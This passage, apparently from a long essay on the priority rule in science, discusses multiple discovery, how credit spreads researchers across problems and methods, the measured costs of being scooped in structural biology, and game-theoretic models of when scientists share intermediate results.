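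A second discovery of the same result can be useful. It helps to confirm the result and makes other scientists more likely to notice it, since the literature contains many findings that everyone overlooked until somebody made them again. This weakens the usual defence of the priority rule, that the second scientist to publish adds nothing to the common fund of knowledge. If esteem should match contribution, as Merton said in 1942, the second scientist deserves some too.

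The same arithmetic shows a weakness in the thesis. With four teams, about a quarter of the problems will go unsolved, yet nearly half of those that are solved will be solved by more than one team. Multiples can therefore be common among successes even when no particular discovery is inevitable. Merton partly conceded this in 1963, writing that discoveries are inevitable only under "still poorly identified" conditions and that historians usually do not know how many people worked on a problem and failed.

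Famous examples also don't show how common multiples are. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects estimates of the rate. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics by Warren Hagstrom, 1.2% said somebody had already anticipated their current project. If the average project was half finished, about 2.5% of projects would be *scooped*, or beaten to publication by someone with the same result. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found a similar rate in structural biology, where 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer.

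Merton could answer that these figures miss the multiples that publication prevented. Clancy tried to allow for this by asking what would happen if the original discoverer gave up. If other scientists had a 2–3% chance each year of publishing the same idea, the chance that nobody published it within twenty years would be 54–67%. This assumes that the yearly chance stays constant, but it might well rise as related knowledge accumulates.

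The Cold War was something like a natural test of Merton's thesis, because it kept American and Soviet mathematicians partly isolated from each other. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it when he learned that Soviet scientists had done a great deal of work on such problems. This example doesn't refute Merton's thesis, but only because he set no deadline for rediscovery. A claim that someone would *eventually* have made a discovery is almost impossible to refute, and it helps little in deciding what the actual discoverer deserves.

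Another objection is that the discoveries in a multiple may not be the same. Wallace wrote his paper within a week of having the idea, while Darwin had collected evidence for twenty years, and Wallace still stressed this difference fifty years later. Freud admitted that the English author had anticipated him, but added that they disagreed on "one very important point". Two discoveries count as one more easily when a historian describes them loosely. *Multiple Discovery* (2026) also discusses cases that do not fit the framework well.

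Even when a discovery is clearly a multiple, the reason it happened more than once may not be clear. Brooke contrasts two explanations. In the first, evidence builds up until the next inference is irresistible. One philosopher argued this about the tetrahedral carbon atom, which Le Bel and van 't Hoff both proposed in 1874. In the second, scientists get the idea from the society they live in. Darwin and Wallace both came from an industrial country full of competition, and both remembered Malthus's work on population at a critical moment. Both explanations make the individual discoverer less important, but under the first the credit goes to earlier scientists, while under the second much of it goes to people who were not scientists.

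Merton's thesis holds up best for discoveries that people expect to be important. Papers on proteins with several independent discoverers averaged 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the others, and the most promising proteins attracted far more teams. Clancy calculates that if the yearly chance of rediscovery were 10%, a figure he uses only as an illustration, the chance of waiting more than twenty years would fall to 12%. He concludes that the core of scientific knowledge is robust, but the smaller findings that extend it are not. The scientists who fight hardest over a great discovery may thus be the easiest to replace, while a minor result that nobody else was looking for might have gone undiscovered for decades without the scientist who found it.

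## What the race to be first does to research

When many scientists pursue the same famous result, some of them would contribute more to knowledge by working on another problem or trying another method. Science has no planner who knows everyone's chances of success and can assign them accordingly, but several philosophers and economists have argued that the hope of credit helps distribute scientists across problems and methods. Other researchers have measured how racing for credit affects the research itself.

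### How a prize can spread researchers over methods

The philosopher Philip Kitcher made the argument with a fable in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). A community of chemists wanted to find the structure of a very important molecule. They could study X-ray photographs of it, or guess and build tinker-toy models. Everyone agreed that X-rays gave an individual chemist the better chance, so all of them, being rational, used X-rays. "They are still working on the problem," Kitcher wrote, because only models could have revealed this structure. The chemists in a neighbouring country cared only about winning a prize. Some of them saw that they had too many rivals using X-rays and switched to models.

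Suppose six researchers each choose between two methods. A method used by n people succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − 0.5ⁿ) if it is the better one and 0.3(1 − 0.5ⁿ) if it is the weaker one. Each extra person raises the probability half as much as the one before, so it stays below 0.6 for the better method and 0.3 for the weaker. The methods succeed or fail independently, and each successful method earns one prize, split equally among the people who used it.

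| Researchers on better and weaker method | Chance that someone solves the problem | Expected prize for each person on the better method | Expected prize for each person on the weaker method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 0 | 0.591 | 0.098 | – |
| 5 and 1 | 0.644 | 0.116 | 0.150 |
| 4 and 2 | 0.661 | 0.141 | 0.113 |
| 3 and 3 | 0.650 | 0.175 | 0.088 |

If all six researchers start on the better method, each can expect 0.098 of a prize. Anyone who moves alone to the weaker method can expect 0.150, so somebody moves. A second person would get 0.113 by moving and 0.116 by staying, so the other five stay on the better method. The community's chance of solving the problem has risen from 0.591 to 0.644, although nobody was trying to raise it. The best split, with four on the better method and two on the weaker, would raise it to 0.661.

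For simplicity, the example awards two prizes when both methods succeed, whereas under the priority rule only one discovery gets credit. Kitcher avoided this difficulty by assuming that the two methods never both succeed. Five and one would still be the stable split if there were a single prize, with a coin toss to decide who gets it when both methods succeed.

Kitcher showed that when extra workers quickly raise a method's chance of success, researchers competing for a prize divide themselves roughly in proportion to how promising the methods are. But he also found that they can get stuck on a popular method when the alternatives achieve almost nothing without a critical mass of workers, because anyone who switches alone gains nothing. His remedy was the laboratory director, who can move a whole group at once. He concluded that "a certain amount of local autocracy" can make a community more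 flexible.

Kitcher's high-minded chemists failed because each judged the methods on their merits and ignored what the others were doing, so their failure does not show that ambition works better than goodwill. Six researchers who cared only about solving the problem, and who took account of one another's choices, would reach the best split, since moving from five and one to four and two raises the chance of success. Kitcher called such people "altruistically rational" and was interested in what happens when real scientists fall short of that ideal. Stubbornness and loyalty can also help to divide the work. In the 1920s and 1930s, a few geologists, such as Alexander du Toit, kept working on continental drift when the geophysical evidence seemed to rule it out.

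An obvious objection is that scientists do not know these probabilities. Kitcher replied that the numbers are idealized versions of rough judgments scientists do make, such as that a method is overcrowded. That reply seems fair for two established methods but less convincing for a method nobody has tried, where a community most needs somebody to take the risk.

### Why pay only the first?

Kitcher's argument depends on a prize, but the prize need not go only to whoever finishes first. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), the philosopher Michael Strevens tried to explain why it does. He treated any system of scientific rewards as a way to allocate people and money among research programmes. According to Rubin and Schneider's *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, he takes the priority rule to have two parts. Science rewards achievement and ignores effort and talent,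 and only the first discovery counts as an achievement.

Strevens compared this rule with other ways of rewarding scientists. If rewards depended on effort or talent, a hard-working researcher would receive as much in a crowded programme as in a neglected one, and would have no reason to move. Rewarding every programme that reaches its goal gives people a reason to spread out, as the six researchers did. Rewarding only the first programme to succeed also spreads them out, but it leads more of them to join the stronger programme.

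The difference becomes visible in a larger community. Suppose 72 researchers choose between the same two methods, whose chances of success have now practically reached their limits of 0.6 and 0.3. If every successful method earns a prize, 48 people choose the better method and 24 the weaker. If there is only one prize, with a coin toss when both methods succeed, 51 choose the better method and 21 the weaker. The better method gains people because, when it succeeds, the other method also succeeds only 30% of the time, compared with 60% for the weaker method.

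Strevens thought this tilt toward the better method was useful when a second discovery of the same thing is worth nothing to society, because work on the weaker method then benefits the community only if the better method fails. But the tilt does not always help, since prize-seekers in the group of six already put one person too many on the better method. The assumption that repeat discoveries are worthless is also doubtful, for the reasons Merton gave.

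Rubin and Schneider object that Strevens assumes the first discoverer will get the prestige. In practice, individual scientists credit whoever they first hear about, and prestige builds up from these separate decisions. James Sakoda published a computer model of racial segregation one issue before Thomas Schelling published his in the same journal, but researchers know this kind of model as the Schelling model, partly because Schelling later wrote an accessible book. In 1935 Grete Hermann found a flaw in John von Neumann's supposed proof that no deeper deterministic theory could underlie quantum mechanics. Physicists took no notice, and John Bell got the credit when he found it again in the 1960s.

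In Rubin and Schneider's model, scientists from marginalized groups can lose credit in this way even when they are equally skilled and nobody is prejudiced against them, because news of their work travels less well through the network. This weakens Strevens's defence on grounds of efficiency as well as fairness. If researchers with few connections expect to lose the credit even when they finish first, the prize gives them little reason to enter the race.

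### When fair credit misdirects effort

In *Mechanisms for (mis)allocating scientific credit* (2011), the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Sigal Oren asked how well credit guides researchers when they choose among problems as well as methods. In their model, each problem has a certain importance, and each researcher has some chance of solving it. Credit is fair in the sense that a solved problem earns credit equal to its importance, and everyone who solved it shares that credit equally. Researchers choose the problem from which they expect the most credit.

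Suppose ten researchers can choose between one major problem worth 10 and nine minor ones worth slightly less than 1 each, and anyone who tries a problem will solve it. If all ten work on the major problem, each gets 1. Nobody can do better by switching, so they all stay and science gains 10. If nine of them had taken the minor problems, one each, science would have gained almost 19. That loss is close to the largest possible. Carmon, Fosli and Gruver (2018), in *Incentives in Choosing Academic Research Projects*, report Kleinberg and Oren's proof that the best assignment is never more than twice as good as the one researchers settle on by themselves.

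Giving credit out of proportion to importance can stop researchers from crowding onto one major problem. If the community gives 6 units of credit for each minor result, nine researchers will prefer these to sharing the major problem with one colleague for 5 each. The community can also favour a person. If one famous researcher gets 95% of the credit for any problem she solves, the others will leave the major problem to her, because they would get at most 0.5 for solving it as well. This favouritism is called the Matthew effect. Kleinberg and Oren showed that both it and giving some questions more credit than they deserve can raise a community's total output.

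Sometimes the hard problem needs the extra credit. *The Authorship Dilemma* (2012) summarises Kleinberg and Oren's main finding as that communities may have to over-reward their key challenges to ensure somebody solves them. The six researchers are a mild example, since a 5% larger prize for success with the weaker method would be enough to move them to the best split of four and two.

Making these corrections requires knowing how important each problem is and how likely each researcher is to solve it. Even then, the best assignment is generally too hard to compute for large communities. Real communities that over-reward a fashionable topic or a famous professor have not done this calculation, so the result does not justify what they do. Merton expected esteem both to match contribution and to motivate useful work, but the result shows that it can motivate useful work without matching contribution.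 In the example, the nine researchers behave most usefully because they would get a bad deal if they competed with the star.

Carmon and colleagues added to the model a *scoop penalty*, the professional and emotional harm of being beaten. It improved the outcome because researchers who dread being scooped avoid crowded problems. When all the researchers are equally able, a suitable penalty guarantees that the best assignment of researchers to problems is less than 1.5 times as good as the one they settle on. However, this result depends on researchers responding to the threat by choosing a different project, and they can also hide their work or rush it.

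### What second place costs

The economists Dasgupta and David (1985), in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, treated science as a community that adds to a public stock of knowledge, while technologists try to profit from what they discover. Like Merton, they argued that rewarding priority fits the norm of disclosure. But in *Toward a new economics of science* (1994), they also warned that competition for priority can lead researchers into "deviant" behaviour. One of their examples was structural biologists who deliberately delayed sharing their data.

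Structural biology has since provided the best measurements of scientific races. Biologists who work out a protein's structure deposit it in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, usually soon after submitting a paper. The archive keeps the structure hidden until about the time the paper appears, typically two to six months later. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which two or more teams had deposited the same structure before any of them could see a rival's. These races involved about 5% of all projects.

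All the teams in these races had nearly finished their work, so a losing team would have published first if its rival had not existed. Prestigious teams sometimes beat obscure ones and sometimes lost to them, and the winner was hard to predict. It is therefore reasonable to attribute the losing team's later disadvantages mostly to losing, though the order of finish was not strictly random.

Losing a race was a moderate setback. Scooped projects were only 2.6% less likely to be published. They appeared in less prestigious journals and were almost 20% less likely to reach one of the top ten. They received 21% fewer citations and were 24% less likely to be among the most-cited tenth of papers from their year. The losing paper received 44% of all citations to the two papers in a race, whereas a strict winner-takes-all rule would have left it with none.

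Most of the difference in citations came from where the papers were published. When Hill and Stein compared papers within the same journal, the gap shrank to 4%. They also found that top journals rarely if ever accepted a paper whose authors had been scooped before submitting it. Readers seem to care much less than editors about who was first.

Publishing a few weeks later can harm a scientist more than it harms the paper, and the effects on scientists lasted longer. Five years later, members of losing teams were about 6% less likely to be depositing structures, and their later work received 20% fewer citations. The citation loss was 34% for newcomers and 16% for veterans.

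Reputation mattered as well as order. A well-known laboratory received 65% of the citations to the two papers when it beat an obscure one, but an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46%, less than the laboratory that came second. This is the Matthew effect among teams that had found the same structure at nearly the same time.

Scientists expect being scooped to be much more common and more damaging than it is. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27%. In the data it was about 3%. They thought a scooped paper would have a 67% chance of being published, but 85% of scooped projects were published. They also expected a scooped paper to get 59% fewer citations than the winning paper.

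The penalty for losing a race may be larger or smaller in other fields. A protein has one correct structure, so the second paper on it is a close substitute for the first, whereas two economists who study the same question are less likely to produce interchangeable papers. But a second structure paper can also offer independent confirmation, which experimental biologists value and a second proof of a theorem may not provide. The figures also exclude teams that gave up before depositing anything.

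Some teams had started their experiments but not yet deposited a structure when they learned that another team had beaten them, so they had time to respond. They took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams scooped after depositing. They tended to add more structures, write more about what the protein does, and use the winner's results to solve their own structures. Some of the seemingly wasted duplication therefore became new work.

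### How racing lowers quality

Charles Darwin complained that naming a species after the first person to describe it put "a premium on hasty and careless work". Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, turned this complaint into a model and tested it. In their model, a team decides how long to work on a promising project. Working longer improves the quality of the work, though by less with each extra month, and increases the risk that a rival will publish first. Apart from an allowance for delay, the team's expected credit is the importance of the project times the quality of the work times the share of credit the team can expect given its chance of publishing first.

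Suppose another month would improve a paper's quality by 5% but reduce the team's chance of publishing first from 50% to 40%. If the winner gets all the credit, the team's expected share of the credit falls by 20%, so it should publish now. If the loser gets 21% less credit than the winner, as the citation figures suggest, the expected share falls by only 2.3%, and the team should wait. But if the team believes that the loser gets 59% less, as the surveyed biologists did, it expects a fall of 8.4% and publishes now. Scientists may therefore rush because they overestimate how much credit they would lose by coming second.

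Rushing should harm important projects most, because they attract the most rivals. To test this, Hill and Stein predicted each structure's importance from facts known before anybody started on it, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They judged quality by the archive's own scores, which measure how detailed the experimental data are and how well the proposed structure fits them. Authors cannot inflate these scores, which do not depend on how interesting the protein is.

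Hill and Stein compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted importance with structures at the 10th. The important ones were 60% more likely to be the subject of a race. Teams finished them more than two months faster, but the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop that large would put an average structure below roughly three-quarters of the others.

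Structures of important proteins might be of lower quality because those proteins are harder to solve. Hill and Stein controlled for measures of complexity, which made little difference, and then compared ordinary laboratories with structural genomics groups. These groups receive government money to solve a wide variety of structures for others to use, and they publish papers on only about 20% of them, compared with more than 80% for other laboratories. If difficulty were the whole explanation, quality should have fallen just as much with importance in these groups. It fell less, as one would expect if racing causes part of the decline.

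The two economists also described hypothetical projects to researchers in several fields, randomly varying how competitive each project seemed. Researchers said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks on the more competitive ones. Such answers are weaker evidence than actual behavior, but they agree with the protein findings and suggest that the problem extends to other fields.

Most of the lost quality eventually returns because other teams solve the same structures again, but repeating the experiments is wasteful. Assuming about $120,000 per structure, Hill and Stein estimate that these repeats have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since the archive opened in 1971, equivalent to 19,000 to 55,000 experiments. A wider range of costs per structure gives $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. In return, other scientists got a rough structure of an important protein a couple of months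 sooner, which could sometimes be very valuable to someone designing a drug.

Scientific American's 2012 editorial *Intense Competition among Scientists Has Gotten out of Hand* suggested that scientists might gladly give up individual rewards for stable support, freer sharing and more rigorous work. The structural genomics groups have something like that arrangement, and they do better work on the proteins that others rush. They support the suggestion only in part, because their task is unusually well defined. Funders can count structures and check their quality, which would be much harder with a search for a new theory.

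### Protecting scooped papers

Rushing could become normal even if no scientist decided to be careless. In *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* (2021), Leo Tiokhin, Minhua Yan and Thomas Morgan simulated a population of scientists who differed in how much data they collected before publishing. Large samples gave more reliable answers but took longer. Scientists copied successful peers, so habits that earned more credit spread. When the community rewarded priority heavily, sample sizes shrank over time and the average study became less informative.

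A laboratory experiment supports the first step of this argument. In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, Tiokhin and Maxime Derex found that people who had to compete to be first gathered less information before answering. The longer process, in which careless habits spread from one generation of scientists to the next, has been shown only in the simulation.

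Tiokhin and colleagues also used the simulation to compare reforms, some of which had unexpected effects. Large rewards for negative results, which many reformers want to reduce publication bias, encouraged smaller samples. Faster decisions by journals might do the same, because a scientist who can publish quickly has more to gain from starting another study right away. Increasing the work needed to start each study helped, because it made running many small studies less worthwhile. Requiring scientists to register a detailed plan in advance is one way to do this.

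Increasing the reward for second place also helped. Several journals already do this through *scoop protection*, a promise to consider a paper even if somebody else has just published the same finding. According to *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?*, a post about the simulation, eLife and all the PLoS journals have adopted such policies. Hill and Stein's results suggest that these policies target the right problem, since most of the loser's citation disadvantage comes from publishing in a lesser journal.

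But in the models where credit spreads researchers across problems, it does so because rivals reduce one another's rewards. Carmon and colleagues considered what happens if everyone who solves a problem gets full credit. Researchers then have no reason to avoid a crowded problem, and all of them may choose the most valuable one. The same can happen if each gets 90% of full credit. Scoop protection this generous would discourage haste, but it would also lead more researchers to duplicate one another's work.

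A protected period of a few months is a smaller change. It helps teams that had nearly finished when a rival published, but not people who start on a problem after somebody has solved it. It might also persuade scientists that losing a race hurts them less than they fear. Hill and Stein suggest that simply giving scientists better information about how races turn out could ease their worries, without changing the actual rewards.

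## When it pays to publish an intermediate result

By the summer of 1958 the American physicists Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes had worked out on paper how a laser could function. They planned to build one, but first they published the design in a journal and applied for a patent. The paper soon made them famous. When Gordon Gould filed a similar application in March 1959, the patent office refused it because Schawlow and Townes had filed first, and Gould won laser patents only after a long legal fight. But the paper also started a race among American laboratories and gave the competitors crucial help. Theodore Maiman won the race in May 1960 with the first working laser.

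In *Is a bird in the hand worth two in the bush?* (2013), the philosopher Thomas Boyer suggests that Schawlow and Townes might have built the first laser themselves if they had kept the principle to themselves. Publishing it helped science, because everyone learned the principle sooner and somebody built a laser sooner, but it is harder to say whether it helped the two physicists.

### Sharing as a Prisoner's Dilemma

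Michael Strevens had earlier defended the priority rule as a way to allocate researchers, but in *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract* (2017) he argued that it discourages sharing just when sharing would help most. Scientists publish a discovery quickly to claim the credit, but until they have made it, sharing their data, techniques and half-formed hypotheses could help a rival make it first. Heesen quotes Strevens as saying that scientists have a powerful incentive not to share results "before you have extracted every last publication from them".

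Heesen points out that this makes sharing a Prisoner's Dilemma, a situation in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each person does better by not cooperating. Suppose two laboratories want to find the same structure. If both keep their progress secret, each has a 30% chance of finding it first, and there is a 40% chance that neither finds it. If both share, each has a 40% chance of finding it first. If only one shares, its chance is 20% and its rival's is 50%. Whatever the other laboratory does, a laboratory raises its chance by 10 percentage points by keeping its progress secret. So both choose secrecy, and each has a 30% chance instead of the 40% it would have if both shared.

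Strevens's solution is a social contract in which self-interested scientists would all agree to share everything, because each expects more credit when everyone shares than when nobody does. On this view, Merton's norm of communism works like such a contract, and scientists obey it partly because others expect them to and may punish them if they don't.

*Openness Norms in AGI Development* raises the objection that sharing everything may not be the best contract. Another contract might, for example, ask the strongest laboratories to share more than the others. Strevens replies that only a few simple contracts are practical. Even a rule that everyone share equal amounts would require scientists to agree on what counts as a unit of information.

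Scientists have sometimes made such an agreement. Boudreau and Lakhani (2014), in *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, describe the Bermuda Principles of the Human Genome Project, under which more than a thousand scientists in over thirty laboratories released DNA sequences within 24 hours of obtaining them. They were racing against the company Celera, which relied on patents and contracts. But the funders could enforce the rule because they made it a condition of stable, guaranteed funding. Rival laboratories with separate funders have no one who can enforce such a rule on all of them.

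### Why selfish scientists may publish anyway

In the example of the two laboratories, only the final discovery earns credit. Boyer asked what happens when every step earns some. In his model, two equally able scientists work through a chain of steps in a fixed order. In each period, each scientist has a probability *p* of completing her current step. The first to publish a step gets its full credit, and publication lets the other scientist catch up completely. Boyer deliberately made this last assumption harsh on the scientist who publishes, since real authors usually keep some know-how that isn't in the paper.

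Boyer proved that a scientist does better by publishing each step as soon as it is finished than by saving everything for the end, provided that all the steps are equally difficult and earn equal credit. This holds for any number of steps and any level of difficulty. Under these conditions, even scientists who care only about their own credit should publish each step, although doing so helps their competitors.

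Suppose that Ann has completed the first of two steps and Bob has not. If she publishes, she gets the credit for the first step and has an even chance of getting the credit for the second. If she hides the result, there is a roughly even chance that Bob completes the first step before she completes the second. He then publishes it and gets the credit, and she still has an even chance of getting the credit for the second step. Otherwise, she completes the second step while he is still working on the first, and she gets the credit for both. Hiding the result therefore lowers her chance of getting the first credit from certainty to about a half, and raises her chance of getting the second from a half to about three quarters. If both steps earn the same credit, she does better by publishing.

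Hiding becomes a good bet if the second step earns more than about twice as much as the first. If the steps earn *v*₁ and *v*₂, Boyer's exact condition for hiding is

*v*₂ > *v*₁(2 − *p*)/(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.1, the second step must earn more than about 2.1 times as much as the first. As research gets harder and *p* gets smaller, this factor approaches 2.

A similar result holds when the steps earn equal credit but differ in difficulty. If the probabilities of completing the first and second steps in one period are *p*₁ and *p*₂, a scientist does better to hide the first result when *p*₂ > *p*₁(2 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₁). If *p*₁ is 0.1, for example, *p*₂ must be above about 0.21. A scientist who has done the hard part can then probably finish the easy part before anyone catches up. Boyer worried less about this kind of secrecy, because the community will not have to wait long for an easy second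 step.

By this test, Schawlow and Townes were right to publish unless the first working laser was worth at least twice as much credit as the idea. It probably wasn't worth that much. Townes shared the 1964 Nobel Prize in Physics for both the principle of the laser and his earlier work on the maser, its microwave forerunner, while Maiman, who built the first working laser, never won a Nobel Prize. But Schawlow and Townes could not have known this in 1958, and they had many competitors, not just one.

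Boyer's thresholds are based on average credit, so they apply to scientists who are indifferent to risk. A researcher whose contract is about to end may prefer guaranteed credit now even when waiting would bring more on average. Boyer also compared only two plans, publishing each step immediately and publishing nothing until the end, and he assumed that scientists choose a plan at the start and stick to it.

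### Heesen's game and proportional credit

Heesen removed several of these restrictions. Any number of scientists can compete in his game, over any number of stages, and they can work at different speeds. Scientist *i* completes stage *j* at a rate λ_ij, so the stage takes her 1/λ_ij units of time on average. Whoever publishes stage *j* first gets *c*_j units of credit. Each time a scientist completes a stage, she decides whether to publish it or keep it secret and start on the next one.

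The result depends on a condition that Heesen calls *proportional credit*. For every scientist *i*, every earlier stage *j* and every later stage *j*′, it requires

*c*_j λ_ij ≥ *c*_j′ λ_ij′.

A stage's credit multiplied by its speed is the credit it offers per unit of expected working time. The condition is that this rate must be at least as high for earlier stages as for later ones.

One of Heesen's examples does not meet this condition. Two equally able scientists compete over two stages, each worth 16 units of credit. Both work three times as fast on the second stage as on the first, taking, say, an average of four months instead of a year. If both share their first-stage results, each can expect 16 units in total.

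Suppose one of them hides her results while her rival shares. Half the time, she completes the first stage before him. Because she then works three times as fast as he does, she has a 75% chance of finishing the project before he catches up, in which case she gets all 32 units. Otherwise he publishes the first stage, and she has an even chance of getting the remaining 16. On average, hiding then gets her 26 units, whereas publishing would have got her 24. The other half of the time, her rival completes the first stage first, and she can expect 8 units either way. Overall, hiding gets her 17 units instead of 16.

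Her rival can expect only 15 units if he goes on sharing, so he hides his results too, and each can again expect 16. They gain nothing from the secrecy, but neither can stop without losing credit to the other. The community also waits longer for the finished work. With the durations above, the project takes eight months on average if both share and nine and a half if both hide.

Dividing the same 32 units in proportion to the time each stage takes changes the outcome. The first stage takes three times as long as the second, so it would earn 24 units and the second would earn 8. A scientist who completes the first stage before her rival can expect 28 units if she publishes her result and 25 if she hides it. If her rival completes it first, she can expect 4 either way. Overall, she can expect 16 units from publishing and 14.5 from hiding.

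| Credit for first and second stage | Both share | One hides, the other shares | Both hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 and 16 | 16 each | 17 for hiding, 15 for sharing | 16 each |
| 24 and 8 | 16 each | 14.5 for hiding, 17.5 for sharing | 16 each |

In the second row, each scientist does better by sharing, whatever the other does. Sharing can pay even if the split is not fully proportional. *The Incentive to Share in the Intermediate Results Game* (Heesen 2017) gives an exact condition for two scientists and two stages. Here the break-even point is 19.2 units for the first stage and 12.8 for the second, so the first stage must earn one and a half times as much as the second, although it takes three times as long.

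Heesen proved that under proportional credit, all scientists who maximise their expected credit will share every stage as soon as they complete it. This holds for any number of scientists and stages, whether or not scientists can tell that a rival has an unpublished result. Scientists who are not perfectly rational will also end up sharing nearly all the time if they occasionally try the other strategy and keep it when it earns more credit, provided such experiments are rare enough.

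Heesen concludes that the norm of communism can survive without a social contract, because researchers who break it reduce their own credit. He also proposes a test of his explanation against Strevens's. If sharing rests on a contract, secrecy cheats a scientist's direct competitors, so they should complain the loudest. In Heesen's game, a scientist who wrongly withholds a result helps her competitors, so the complaints should come from people working on neighbouring problems. The dispute over pulsars favours Strevens's explanation, since competitors accused the Cambridge astronomers of secrecy. But it is a single case, and those competitors also wanted the data for follow-up work, so they were working on neighbouring problems as well.

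### More rivals and stronger rivals

The work on intermediate results was a multiple discovery. Heesen developed his game independently, then found that the computer scientists Siddhartha Banerjee, Ashish Goel and Anilesh Krishnaswamy had published an essentially identical one in 2014. As far as he knew, they and Boyer were unaware of each other. Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy had already proved, under a more general condition than Heesen's, that sharing is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by hiding results while everyone else shares. Heesen added a proof that it is the only equilibrium under proportional credit.

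In *Re-incentivizing Discovery*, the long version of their paper, Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy (2016) show how far credit can depart from proportionality. They consider researchers who differ in general ability but find the same stages hard. If the stages form a single sequence, an early stage needs only a fraction α of its proportional credit, where α is the ablest researcher's share of everyone's combined ability. With two equally able researchers, α is one half, which gives the break-even point in Heesen's example, and with ten it is one tenth.

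More competition therefore makes sharing more attractive, as long as the others share. A scientist with one rival may keep her lead for months, but if she has nine, one of them will probably catch up soon and take credit for the stage she hid. In the example with 16 units for each stage, a third equally able scientist would make hiding and sharing equally good, and a fourth would make sharing better.

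The most productive scientist has the most reason to keep an intermediate result secret, since she is the most likely to finish before anyone catches up. In Heesen's example, two scientists work on two stages that earn equal credit, and both work 50% faster on the second stage. The more productive one gains from secrecy only if she is more than twice as productive as the other. So a field with one dominant laboratory is more vulnerable to secrecy than a field with many equal ones.

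Having a large number of researchers protects less against hiding results when some form alliances, sharing privately with a few partners but not with everyone else. To ensure that no such group gains, Banerjee and colleagues require early stages to earn a larger fraction of their proportional credit, equal to one minus the weakest researcher's share of the total ability. For ten equally able researchers, this raises the fraction from one tenth to nine tenths.

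Secrecy can waste much time on long projects. Suppose ten equally fast researchers work on a project with ten stages, each of which would take one of them a year on average. If they share their progress, they finish in about a year. If only the last stage earns credit, they all hide their progress and work through every stage alone, and the fastest takes about 5.7 years on average. Banerjee and colleagues show that on long projects the delay grows in proportion to the number of researchers.

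To prevent this, a community or a funder would need to know how difficult each stage is, though a rough idea is often enough. With two equal researchers, rewards proportional to estimated difficulty still work if every estimate is within a third of the true value, and with ten, the estimates can be wrong by about 80%.

### Where the assumptions fail

Real communities may not reward difficulty even roughly. Heesen concedes that credit tends to follow the social value of a result, and that whoever completes the last stage and "puts it all together" may get an especially large share. The mathematician with a lemma faces this problem if people will remember only the theorem. The models explain her silence as well as they explain other scientists' openness, so they support Heesen's account of the norm only in fields where early stages earn enough credit. He suggests that communities that want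 more sharing should enforce proportional credit. Whether difficulty is also a fair basis for credit is a separate, moral question.

The models so far have also assumed that researchers must complete the stages in one fixed order. Heesen's results, and those of Banerjee and colleagues, extend to projects in which several tasks are open at once and some depend on others. In such projects, early tasks must earn their full proportional credit, because the reduced fraction α no longer guarantees sharing.

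In this more complicated setting, the researchers who share also tend to herd, all working on the same task at the same time. Herding does no harm in the model if the researchers differ only in general ability. If they have different specialities, they may take much longer than they would with a better division of labour, so credit that makes people share does not necessarily spread them over the right tasks.

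A more serious assumption is that somebody always finishes the project and nobody gives up. The total credit is then fixed, so one scientist can gain only what another loses. In Strevens's model, the project may fail. Sharing improves the odds of success, so it can increase the total credit and leave everyone better off. Heesen left open whether scientists would still share without a contract in a game where the project can fail and intermediate results earn credit.

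A scientist may also publish an intermediate result to make rivals quit. *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2004) models two firms that must each decide whether to pay for a second stage of research. A leader who discloses her results helps the follower but also signals that she intends to continue. When the second stage is cheap, the follower will continue regardless, so the leader doesn't disclose. When it is moderately expensive and the two products would not compete too fiercely, a leader with promising results discloses them, but a leader with very good results often keeps them secret because they would help her rival too much.

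In Gill's model, intermediate results have no value in themselves, so the leader discloses them without receiving credit. Gill notes that his reasoning also applies to academics who circulate working papers. In fields where researchers can be discouraged from competing, early publication is therefore not always a sign of generosity or fair credit, and researchers may keep the most valuable intermediate results secret.

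The models also apply only to results that are large enough to publish. Strevens objected that if credit alone makes scientists share, they won't share raw data, details of their methods, or anything else that journals don't normally print. Heesen replied that scientists share such material much less often, so there may be no norm of sharing it to explain. He added that a community that wants such material shared should give credit for sharing it.

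Boyer considered what would happen if a new journal accepted half-steps, each worth half as much as a full one. The steps would still be equal, so scientists should publish the halves immediately, and by the same argument the quarters. He thought the work of writing, reviewing and finding so many papers would eventually set a lower limit on their size. He also conjectured that when small and large steps alternate, scientists will combine them into packages of similar value and publish each package as soon as it is complete. This would partly explain why papers in a field tend to be similar in size.

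Rewarding small reports also gives people a reason to fabricate them. *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (2026) analyses a contract between a funder and a researcher who can privately learn how good a project is and may conceal or fake such findings. In the best contract, the researcher's bonus for success depends only on when he succeeds, and his reports need not affect his pay. The researcher in this model has no competitors, so the result does not contradict Heesen's. But it suggests that credit for small findings works best when other people can check them, as they can with a lemma or a DNA sequence.

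### What researchers share before publication

Jerry Thursby, Carolin Haeussler and colleagues surveyed 7,103 academic researchers in nine fields in the United States, Germany and Switzerland for *Prepublication Disclosure of Scientific Results* (2018). About 67% had disclosed work before publication, according to Yirka's *Study of prepublication disclosure shows some do and some don't* (2018). Physics World's *Most researchers disclose their results before publication* reports that about 75% of mathematicians, biologists and social scientists had done so, compared with 67% of physical scientists, 55% of engineers and 40% of computer scientists.

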